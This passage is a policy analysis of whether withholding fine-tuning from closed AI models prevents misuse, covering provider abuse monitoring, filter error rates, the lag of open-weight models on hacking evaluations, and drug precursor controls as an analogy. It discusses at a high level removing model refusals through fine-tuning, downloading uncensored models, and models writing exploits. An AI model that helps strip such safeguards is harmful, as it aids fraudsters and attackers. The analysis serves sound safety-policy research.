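Providers usually warn customers before cutting them off. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a process in which an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. OpenAI may also suspend access temporarily when suspicious hacking activity passes a threshold. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a similar process that starts with an email asking about the customer's purpose, then moves to temporary usage limits and finally suspension. Google employees can also correct a classifier's mistake.

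A week's notice is reasonable for a company whose users caused the problem. It offers less protection against someone who can misuse the model in an afternoon, although OpenAI can return errors during that week.

Closing an account can also punish innocent users, because an app may serve thousands of people through one account and only one may be a fraudster. Since 11 November 2026, Google Cloud has let such apps attach an anonymous label to each user's requests, so that Google can trace a violation to one person instead of acting against the whole project.

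When a provider closes an account, the user also loses the fine-tuned model, whereas nobody can take back a model with open weights. But a banned fraudster still has the training examples and can start again elsewhere.

### Why most flagged jobs may be lawful

Harmful jobs are probably a tiny fraction of the total, so even when a filter is accurate, most of the jobs it flags are harmless. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real service.

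Suppose customers submit 100,000 fine-tuning jobs in a year, and 20 of them are harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones:

- harmful jobs flagged: 0.90 × 20 = 18
- lawful jobs flagged: 0.01 × 99,980 ≈ 1,000

So the filter flags about 1,018 jobs, of which 18, or fewer than 2%, are harmful. If a provider refused them all and reported 1,018 cases of misuse prevented, it would overstate the number more than fiftyfold. If reviewers spent half an hour on each flagged job, they would need about 500 hours to find the 18 harmful ones, and they would never see the two that the filter missed.

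A second filter with the same accuracy helps, but the provider has to choose whether to reduce false positives or false negatives. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the two filters make errors independently.

| Rule for refusing a job | Harmful jobs refused, of 20 | Lawful jobs refused, of 99,980 |
|---|---|---|
| One filter flags it | 18 | about 1,000 |
| Both filters flag it | about 16 | about 10 |
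| Either filter flags it | nearly 20 | about 1,990 |

In this example, requiring both flags spares 990 lawful customers and lets through only about two more harmful jobs. Real filters won't do this well because they look for similar things, so a job flagged by one is more likely to be flagged by the other.

The result also depends heavily on how common harmful jobs are. If 2,000 jobs were harmful instead of 20, the first filter would flag 1,800 harmful jobs and 980 lawful ones, so most refusals would be right. OpenAI's and Microsoft's guides to their tests give neither error rates nor the share of jobs that turn out to be harmful, so an outsider can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

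### What fine-tuning adds to prompting

When a provider refuses to let someone fine-tune a model, that person can often still prompt the provider's models, so the refusal removes only what fine-tuning would have added. If, to use invented numbers again, a fraudster would cheat 100 people a month with a fine-tuned model and 90 with careful prompts, the refusal protects at most ten people a month. Open-weight models can only lower that number.

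Lawful uses give some idea of how much difference fine-tuning can make. Google Cloud recommends it when prompts don't work consistently enough, when the model should keep to a persona, or when the desired behaviour is hard to put into words. Fine-tuning also shortens prompts, because customers no longer have to include examples in each one. In Anthropic's forum-moderation demonstration, it raised accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6%, which cuts the errors in 1,000 comments from 185 to 4. It also reduced the text processed per query by 85%.

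Fine-tuning is much worse at giving a model broad new knowledge than at teaching it a defined skill. A table in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Best practices and lessons for fine-tuning Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku* (2024), a repost of advice from Amazon, rates teaching a defined skill, such as sorting support tickets, "High" and teaching facts for the model to use in general tasks "Low".

A misuser would get the same benefits, plus fewer refusals. How much that matters depends on the harm.

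Fraud, harassment and propaganda involve repeating one task many times, in one voice, at low cost, which fine-tuning is good at. Fine-tuning plausibly helps people do these things, but the benefit is probably shrinking. OpenAI said when it closed its fine-tuning service that customers need fine-tuning less than they used to. If so, the same should be true of fraudsters.

**Chemical and biological weapons** are different because someone seeking a weapon mostly needs knowledge, and a small training file is a poor way to supply it. Fine-tuning could instead unlock knowledge that the model already has but refuses to share. That helps little if the model knows nothing dangerous or if prompting gets the answer anyway. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the cost of getting past safeguards by prompting varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models. The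 value of removing those safeguards by fine-tuning must therefore vary widely too.

Fine-tuning would therefore help a would-be poisoner most on a very capable model with strong safeguards. Withholding fine-tuning for such models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, probably prevents more serious harm than even good screening of every job on an older model.

**Hacking** falls in between. Fine-tuning can improve a model's software skills, as Cosine's 2024 record showed, but a hacker can now get much of that skill by prompting a newer general-purpose model. Whether fine-tuning still adds much beyond removing refusals is unclear.

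Sexual images of real people are the clearest example of misuse that depends on fine-tuning, because an image model can't reproduce a private person's face from a written description if its training data included no pictures of them. People already make these images with open models.

The evidence for all of this is thin. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* argued in 2023 that easier fine-tuning might help malicious users and hinder oversight, but did not measure how much. The 2023 experiment in the Stanford brief measured whether models answered harmful requests, not whether the answers would have helped anyone carry out an attack or whether a patient person could have got them by prompting. The providers' own comparisons of fine-tuning with prompting come from lawful work such as moderating forums, so they don't show how many more people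 a fraudster would cheat by fine-tuning a model instead of prompting it.

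## How close open-weight models come as a substitute

When a closed provider refuses to let someone fine-tune a model, that person loses only the difference in capability between that model and the best open-weight alternative. Open-weight models are several months behind the best closed models. However, open-weight models better than GPT-4.1, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune, have been available since 2025.

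### How testers measure the lag

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. To measure it, testers give both kinds of model the same tasks, find the earliest closed model that did as well as the open one, and subtract the release dates. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. If it performs like Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, the lag is four months.

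This is simple with one test and harder with twenty, because one model may be better at mathematics and another at programming. Testers therefore often combine many results into a single score. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, does this with item response theory, a method also used to score exams. From the record of which models solved which tasks, it estimates how hard each task is and how able each model is. On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

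odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has odds of success of 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. A model that scores 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance. The research group Epoch AI also combines many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A lag measured this way gives the age of the closed models that today's open ones match, but it doesn't predict when an open model will match today's best closed one. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them.

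### What testers found in 2026

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years' experience in security. It also tested whether models could attack simulated computer networks from start to finish. One of these tests, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks it would take a human expert 20 hours.

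GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks, at every level of difficulty, as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long job going.

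CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers science, mathematics and programming as well as hacking. It found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its overall hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The British institute, using different tests, also found a four-month gap on short hacking tasks. In May, CAISI (2026) had put an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the most capable models of the day.

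In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January on its general index. It found a longer lag for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry looked at GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, using an index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Most of these measure how well a model writes exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

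Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, started from landmark closed models and measured how long open ones took to match them on tests that were new at the time. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, kept its lead for 8.5 months, Opus 4.5 for 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 for six months.

| Tester and date | Open-weight model | What they tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
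| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, May | Best available since January | Overall ability | 4 on average |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | just under 7 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | about 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | about 4 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | Programming, research and office work | 4.8 and 6 |
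| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, mostly writing exploits | 6 to 7 |

This table does not establish a trend, because different testers measured different things. AISI did make comparable measurements over time and found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the general figure rose slightly, from an average of about three months in October 2025 to four the following May.

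### Why the estimates differ

The length of the task explains part of the spread. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security research firm Irregular found the same pattern as AISI. Irregular judged GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on self-contained problems, but GLM-5.2 solved none of a set of longer attack scenarios, where the two closed models did better. GLM-5.2 is therefore a weaker substitute for someone who needs a model to carry out a long, unsupervised attack than for someone who needs help with one step of it.

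A second reason is that some tests are public. Developers can train a model on the questions, or on thousands of similar ones, which raises its score more than its usefulness. Cloutier and colleagues say that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own mix of tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

CAISI's figures show how much this can matter. On SWE-bench Verified, the public test of fixing bugs in real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and keeps to itself, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. There GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. (The two tests involve different work, so secrecy may not account for the whole difference.)

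Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 trailed closed models by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Some of the extra lag on private benchmarks may come from how the models are tested. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers.

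Private tests are probably the better guide to misuse that involves an unfamiliar problem, like breaking into a particular company's network. They matter less for tasks that open models already do well enough, such as writing fraudulent emails.

Even a single tester's numbers can look inconsistent. In May, Epoch AI described the gap both as four months and as 8 points on its index. Its separate analysis found that the best closed models had been gaining 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points takes about seven months. A likely reason is that closed models improve in jumps. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, still below the 153.5 scored by Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier.

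Comparing release dates also understates how far open models are behind what the companies have in their laboratories. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. This lag matters for forecasting, but it doesn't change what a refused customer has lost, because nobody outside the company could use the unreleased model either.

### Compared with the closed models that customers could train

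All the lags above are measured against the best or nearly the best closed models, which customers could rarely fine-tune. OpenAI mainly offered fine-tuning for the GPT-4.1 family, from April 2025. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed the same family, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, with GPT-5 only as a private preview. Google offered fine-tuning for its Gemini 2.5 models and, unusually, some newer ones.

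The table compares several of these with open-weight models, using scores Epoch AI published in May. Each open model scored higher than the model it is compared with, but may not have been the first to do so.

| Closed model | Released | Score | Open-weight model that scored higher | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 137.6 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 142.2 |
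| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 140.4 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 142.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 146.7 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 146.9 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 |
| GPT-5 (private preview only) | August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 156.3 | None by May 2026 | | |

GPT-4.1 was ahead of open-weight models for six weeks at most. By August 2025, OpenAI itself had released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that scored 140.8. Cloutier and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 had practically matched GPT-4o even earlier, in December 2024.

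Some of the differences are small. Epoch AI's margins of error for o4-mini and Kimi K2.5 overlap heavily, so the two may be equally good. Open models have also improved since then. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7 on Epoch AI's index, well above o4-mini. In a later joint test with AISI, CAISI found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at hacking.

When OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service in May 2026, anyone it turned away could download an open-weight model at least as capable as those they could no longer fine-tune. They lost a convenient service that they may already have known how to use.

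Google is the exception. StreamingMeme's June list of models that customers could tune included Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was then ahead of every open-weight model. It probably no longer is. Closed models first reached its score in February, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so open models lagging by four to eight months would have matched it between June and October. In November, Google opened a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to fine-tuning. If that model is ahead of the open ones, a misuser whom Google screens out loses some ability for a while.

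A general index is an imprecise measure of how well an open model can replace a closed one for misuse. It combines tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, none of which measures how well a model keeps up a false romance over three weeks. Speed might also matter to someone sending thousands of messages, and DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, while GPT-4.1 doesn't. The scores also describe models before any fine-tuning. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 could beat a stronger open model at one narrow job, but it could lose that advantage if someone fine-tuned the open model for the same job.

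### The gap to models that nobody outside can train

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best closed models had scored about 159 in May. The top score therefore rose about 15 points in half a year, twice the earlier pace, so the four-month average from the spring may no longer hold.

Hacking tests give a more concrete idea of what someone with only open weights lacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs from websites. The leading closed models achieved the most serious result, an exploit that lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while the open-weight Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

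In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker who can try ten times cares more about the best attempt than the average. A real company would be a harder target, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

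GLM-5.3 has since narrowed the gap. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded from an open model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model, because both can build complete exploits without help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with open models. If GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models when it was announced in August, as Barry's lag implies, it matches closed models from before Mythos Preview. These findings are compatible, because GLM-5.3 may do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview but less often and less well.

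So when developers withhold fine-tuning for models like Fable 5.2, people can't get whatever it would have added to prompting, and for some months no open-weight model makes up for that.

### Price, hardware, skill and data

How well an open model substitutes for a closed one of equal ability also depends on what it costs to run, and the open model usually costs less. AISI compared pairs of open and closed models on the price of a long attack on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, and on the price of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

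| Pair of models | Long network run: closed / open | One task that both always solve: closed / open |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | about $85 / $46 | $15.17 / $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | about $85 / $1.19 | $12.50 / $0.28 |

These are the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other companies, so real costs may vary. Restricting the comparison to tasks that both models always solve also makes the cheaper one look better, since a model that often fails has to try again. Even so, if DeepSeek V4-Pro succeeded only once in ten attempts at the same price per attempt, each success would cost $2.80, less than a quarter of what a success costs with Opus 4.5, which solves these tasks every time. In real hacking, though, each failed attempt may also alert the victim.

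Price is even less of an obstacle to fraud. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives GLM-5.2's price as $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written. A fraudster who had it answer 10,000 messages, reading 500 tokens and writing 200 each time, would pay $15.80, or somewhat more if the model reasoned before answering. Developing software exploits can cost far more. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) spent about $1,000 on computing for each working attack against the Firefox browser with GLM-5.3, which would deter a casual attacker but would be a minor expense for a criminal group.

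Running the best open models on one's own machine is much harder. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In the compressed format that CAISI used for GLM-5.2, which stores each parameter in one byte, the weights alone would fill 320 gigabytes of memory. A good gaming graphics card has perhaps a tenth of that. CAISI used data-centre processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, though anyone can rent them by the hour. Training a model takes more memory than running it, even with LoRA.

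But few misusers need the best open model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier models within a year. If that has continued, a model that runs on a gaming computer today should be better than GPT-4.1, which came out 20 months ago and wasn't the most capable model at the time.

The skill required is harder to quantify. CAISI reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores for GLM-5.2 to check that it had configured the model correctly. It also found that scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower without a particular prompt that Z.ai supplied. A beginner may not know about this prompt, and would then get slightly worse results than the measurements imply. Fine-tuning the model gives them more chances to make mistakes.

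Microsoft's fine-tuning service uses the same format for training examples, short conversations, for both GPT models and Meta's open-weight Llama. A customer who is refused can therefore reuse their training file elsewhere with little or no editing, though they have to repeat the training.

Someone without training data has to do the same work to collect it whether the model is open-weight or closed. Microsoft warns that ten examples will hardly change a model's answers, and recommends hundreds or thousands. Teaching a model a new task takes far more data than removing its refusals, and a misuser who only wants the refusals removed needs no data, because they can download an uncensored model.

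### Renting the training

People who can't manage the hardware or the software can pay a company to handle both. Fireworks, which runs open models for its customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Thinking Machines' Tinker and Together AI let customers train models as well as run them. Switching to either from a closed fine-tuning service means opening a new account, uploading the training file again and doing some work on the settings.

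A company like this is in much the same position as OpenAI was, and could run every check that closed providers run. It is unclear how strictly Tinker and Together AI check their customers, which matters a good deal to the argument about displacement. If they screen well, a fraudster who was refused by a closed provider and wanted an easy substitute would face a second set of checks. Otherwise, the fraudster would get nearly all the convenience of the closed service with less supervision.

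Microsoft's Foundry platform fine-tunes both closed GPT models and, in a public preview, four open-weight models, which are Llama 3.3 70B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the small Ministral 3B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Customers need an Azure account for either kind, so Microsoft at least knows whom it bills. Its guide mentions safety evaluations when explaining how to pause a training job, a feature that works only with OpenAI's models. It's unclear whether Microsoft tests the retrained Llama and Qwen models in the same way. None of the four is among the best open models, and anyone who wants to train one of those, such as Kimi or GLM, has to do it elsewhere.

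Unlike OpenAI, a host also can't stop customers from using a model once they have downloaded the trained weights, even if it closes their accounts. And a customer who fails one host's checks can try another, so these checks, like a closed provider's, probably stop people who give up easily.

### Training on a closed model's answers

Open-weight developers can shorten the lag through distillation. They send a closed model a large number of questions, collect its answers and fine-tune their own model on the pairs. They don't need the closed model's weights, because their model learns to imitate its answers, including worked solutions that would have taken human experts a long time to write.

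Cloutier and colleagues list distillation as one reason that no lead lasts. They describe how a leading company makes an advance and releases a model, and its rivals work out what it did and reproduce it. But Cloutier and colleagues don't separate the effect of distillation from that of ordinary research. Catch-up times would also have fallen if open developers had acquired more computing power or hired better people.

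The size of the effect is therefore unknown. One could estimate it by training two copies of the same open model, one with a closed model's answers and one without, and comparing their scores. To use invented numbers, if the first copy scored 3 points higher on Epoch AI's index and the frontier was rising by 14 points a year, distillation would have saved about 3 / 14 × 12 ≈ 2.6 months. This might exaggerate the benefit, because a model trained on another's answers tends to do best on the kinds of question it has seen answered, and many questions on public tests are of familiar kinds.

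Distillation also works on a small scale. Someone whom OpenAI won't allow to fine-tune its models can ask a current one for 500 good replies to ordinary customer messages and train an open model on them. Refusals hinder this when the replies would be openly harmful, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, but not when they are the friendly, persuasive messages that make up most of what a fraudster needs.

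Closing a fine-tuning service does nothing to prevent this kind of copying, which requires only a model's ordinary answers. Withholding the model itself does more. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, which kept most would-be copiers from collecting its answers. Even so, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four months later and held back its weights for only two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

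## What precursor controls did to drug supply, and how long the effect lasted

When governments restricted the sale of drug precursors, supply sometimes fell sharply, usually for a few months or years. More often, researchers found no useful effect. The size of the drop and the speed of the rebound varied widely, even between restrictions on precursors for the same drug.

### Fourteen successes out of 37

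Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, searched 13 databases for studies that measured what happened after a restriction. They found 26 studies, published between 2003 and 2023, covering 37 interventions. Most of the interventions were laws or phases of laws, and two were closures of companies that had diverted chemicals to drug producers. Giommoni and colleagues judged 14 interventions effective and 23 ineffective.

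Success depended on where in the supply chain the government acted. Both company closures worked, as did five of the ten wholesale restrictions, but only seven of the 25 retail restrictions. Some of those seven reduced the number of illegal laboratories that police found without making the drug scarcer or more expensive. The ineffective interventions covered chemicals that producers weren't using, affected only small producers, or left producers free to find another source.

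The total of 14 is a rough guide at best. Giommoni and colleagues didn't average the results because the restrictions and the ways of measuring them differed too much. Twenty-three of the 26 studies concern methamphetamine, none covers fentanyl, and 20 come from the United States. The studies also include little information about enforcement, so it is unclear whether passing a law is enough or whether inspectors must also visit warehouses.

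### How researchers estimate the effect

Nobody assigns precursor laws at random, so researchers can't run the kind of trial they would use for a new medicine. Instead, 24 of the 26 studies used an interrupted time series. The researchers take a regular measurement, such as monthly hospital admissions, from well before a law to well after it. They work out how the number was already changing and check whether it left that path when the law took effect. In its simplest form, the model is:

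admissions in month t = starting level + trend × t + effect × (0 before the law, 1 after) + random variation

Suppose monthly hospital admissions are rising by 5 each month and reach 200 just before a law begins. Six months later, they would reach 230 if the trend continued, but hospitals record 150. A before-and-after comparison gives a fall of 50, or 25%. A time-series analysis gives a fall of 80, or 35%, because it compares 150 with the expected 230.

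A team led by James Cunningham wrote 12 of the 26 studies, using a version of this method that also accounts for seasonal patterns and for how each month's figure tends to resemble the last. In most of the 12, the team checked the result against a drug that the law shouldn't have affected. If arrests for methamphetamine and marijuana fall together, the police may just be making fewer arrests.

The method's main weakness is that it can't separate the effects of simultaneous changes. If a government tightens a chemical law in the same month that police break up a large gang, either could have caused the drop that follows. Giommoni and colleagues rated seven studies as having a high risk of this problem. A few researchers reduced the risk by comparing American states that changed their laws at different times, since an unrelated event is unlikely to occur in each state just as its law changes.

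### The 1989 American law

The US Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act took effect in November 1989. It required companies that made, imported, exported or distributed certain chemicals to keep records of their sales and report suspicious ones. They also had to give the authorities 15 days' notice of large imports and exports. Officials could inspect the records, halt shipments and bar customers.

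The law covered chemicals used to make heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine, and the supply of all three appears to have fallen. The price of heroin in the United States rose by 93%, its purity fell by 40%, and the disruption lasted two to five years. Cocaine prices rose by 36% for one to two years. In California, hospital admissions related to methamphetamine fell by 35%. Methamphetamine purity nationwide fell by about 17 percentage points, started to recover after three years, and had regained more than 80% of its earlier level within five.

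In California, arrests for methamphetamine, heroin and cocaine all fell, but arrests for marijuana, which needs no precursor chemicals and so serves as a comparison, did not. The study that estimated heroin price and purity had no comparison drug, so its estimates can't be checked in the same way.

The timing of these changes is also suspicious. Giommoni (2024) points out in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* that cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from Colombian fields to American streets, and that heroin may take about as long. Yet Cunningham's team found that prices and purity changed as soon as the law took effect. The team explains this by saying that producers kept no stockpiles of the chemicals. That would explain why production stopped quickly, but not why the market changed while drugs made earlier were still on their way to buyers. Dealers who heard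 about the shortage could raise prices early, but they would have less reason to dilute stock they already had.

### The 1995 closure

The best-supported case is methamphetamine in California in 1995, when the authorities shut down a company that was diverting precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment fell by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people who had been arrested fell by 55%.

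Most of these effects didn't last. The price returned to normal within four months, and purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. Measured by price, the offset (the share of the initial effect that substitution later cancels) had reached 1 by the fourth month. But hospital admissions were still well below their earlier level then, so a researcher who looked only at prices would have declared the closure a failure too soon.

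Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. A restriction can therefore greatly reduce one kind of harm without much changing another.

The closure may not have caused the drop, because a new federal law on precursors took effect within months of it, in August 1995. Cunningham's team credited that law with a 48% fall in hospital admissions and a 51% fall in arrests in California, almost the same figures that Dobkin and Nicosia attributed to the closure. The two teams were probably measuring the same event. Their agreement strengthens the evidence that supply collapsed, but it doesn't show whether the law or the closure caused the collapse. Giommoni and colleagues count both the law and the closure as effective interventions, so their 14 successes may include one counted twice.

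### The 2007 closure in Mexico

In March 2007, Mexican authorities took legal action against the head of Unimed Pharm Chem de México, a pharmaceutical company they suspected of illegally importing pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine and methamphetamine precursor. They seized more than $200 million in cash and alleged that the company had used falsified import permits.

Admissions for methamphetamine treatment then fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas, and stayed lower until 2008. The number of people in the United States who said they had used the drug in the past month fell by 45%. It had partly recovered by 2013 but was still down when the data ended in 2014.

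Mexico's broader rules did much less. Limits on pseudoephedrine imports in late 2005 reduced treatment admissions by about 12% for a year. A near-total ban in 2008 reduced them by 15% in Mexico and had no measurable effect in the United States. One possible reason is that the closure had already removed the main source. It is hard to attribute seven years of lower use to the closure alone, because Mexico began requiring prescriptions for pseudoephedrine six months later and introduced the ban the following year.

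### How long the effects lasted

| Restriction and drug | First effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 US law, heroin | Price up 93% | 2 to 5 years |
| 1989 US law, cocaine | Price up 36% | 1 to 2 years |
| 1989 US law, methamphetamine | Hospital admissions in California down 35% | Up to 3 years |
| 1995 closure, methamphetamine | Price tripled | 4 months |
| 1995 closure, methamphetamine | Hospital admissions down 50% | Mostly gone within 18 months |
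| 2005 Mexican import limits, methamphetamine | Treatment admissions in Mexico down 12% | 1 year |
| 2007 Mexican closure, methamphetamine | Treatment admissions in Mexico down 56% | Until 2008 |
| 2007 Mexican closure, methamphetamine | Past-month use in the US down 45% | Still lower in 2014 |
| 2006 US rule on sodium permanganate, cocaine | Price doubled, past-year use down 32% | Little or no recovery after 5 to 8 years |

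Giommoni and colleagues conclude that effects on methamphetamine typically last between four months and two years, while effects on heroin and cocaine last longer. They think this is because methamphetamine producers can more easily change their ingredients or move. This doesn't fit their account of the 2007 closure, after which American use stayed low for seven years. Part of the difference may come from measuring use rather than price, because prices can recover as soon as a new shipment arrives, while some people who stopped using the drug during a shortage don't start again when it ends.

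### Doubts about the largest effects

In December 2006, the United States began regulating large sales of sodium permanganate, an industrial chemical that cocaine producers were using. Cunningham's team found that the price of cocaine doubled, its purity fell by 35% and the number of users fell by about a third (last row of the table). If these findings are right, the regulation was one of the greatest successes in the history of drug policy, and the government achieved it with paperwork, without imprisoning anyone.

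Jonathan Caulkins, who studies drug markets at Carnegie Mellon University, called the results "unprecedented and wholly unanticipated". He argued that the research was either the most important drug policy paper of the century or wrong, and asked others to reproduce it, test it on data from other countries and look for different kinds of evidence. It should be possible to test the finding in other countries because nearly all the world's cocaine comes from South America. If the American rule disrupted production there, cocaine should also have become scarcer in Europe.

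Giommoni describes a rival explanation. After Juan Manuel Santos became defence minister in July 2006, Colombia changed its strategy from destroying coca crops to disrupting cocaine production and trafficking. Between 2006 and 2009, cocaine seizures rose by 60% and laboratory shutdowns by 26%. An interrupted time series has trouble separating the effects of two changes that happen at about the same time. Comparing cocaine with heroin or marijuana doesn't help, because neither the precursor controls nor a Colombian campaign against cocaine would have affected those drugs.

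Other results from the same team are hard to reconcile. Canada tightened its rules three times between January 2003 and January 2004. The purity of methamphetamine in the United States rose by 16 and then 14 percentage points after the first two changes, and fell by 14 after the third. In two studies of Mexico's import limits, the team dated the start of the restrictions to November 2005. In a third, it added an earlier intervention in January 2005, when Mexico had only decided to strengthen its controls. That date coincided with a sudden change in the data. Giommoni found no evidence of deliberate manipulation but recommends that researchers register their methods before they see the results.

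The methamphetamine collapse of 1995 is well established despite these problems, because separate teams found it using several measures. Most of the evidence for very large and long-lasting effects on cocaine comes from Cunningham's team. A 2017 study by Delcher and colleagues, which Giommoni and colleagues cite, offers some outside support. It found fewer hospital stays among mothers and newborns after the 2006 rule, with little or no rebound after seven years, but Colombia's campaign against cocaine could also explain that result.

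### The fall in fentanyl deaths

Fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, provides a newer and much larger test. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) reports that annual US deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in 15 years to a peak of 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024, the annual rate had fallen by over a third. The paper suggests that a major disruption in the illegal fentanyl trade, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", was partly responsible for the fall. Caulkins, who had doubted the cocaine results, is a co-author.

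Final government counts for calendar years show a similar fall, from 72,776 deaths in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024, according to *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, which Liu (2026) presented to Congress. The provisional estimate for 2025 is about 38,000, so the number has nearly halved in two years.

Traffickers don't publish production figures, so Vangelov and colleagues combined several indirect signs of a shortage:

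- **Purity.** The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) tests fentanyl that police seize. The purity of the powder fell from about 25% in 2023 to 11% by the end of 2024.
- **Seizures.** The DEA seized 29,000 kilograms in 2023 and 23,000 in 2024, according to Hille, in *Fentanyl pipeline snapped*.
- **Users' reports.** On a Reddit forum about fentanyl, use of the word "drought" rose 10 to 15 times in 2023, as EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, reports.
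- **Canada.** Deaths fell there at about the same time, although Canada's drug policies are very different.

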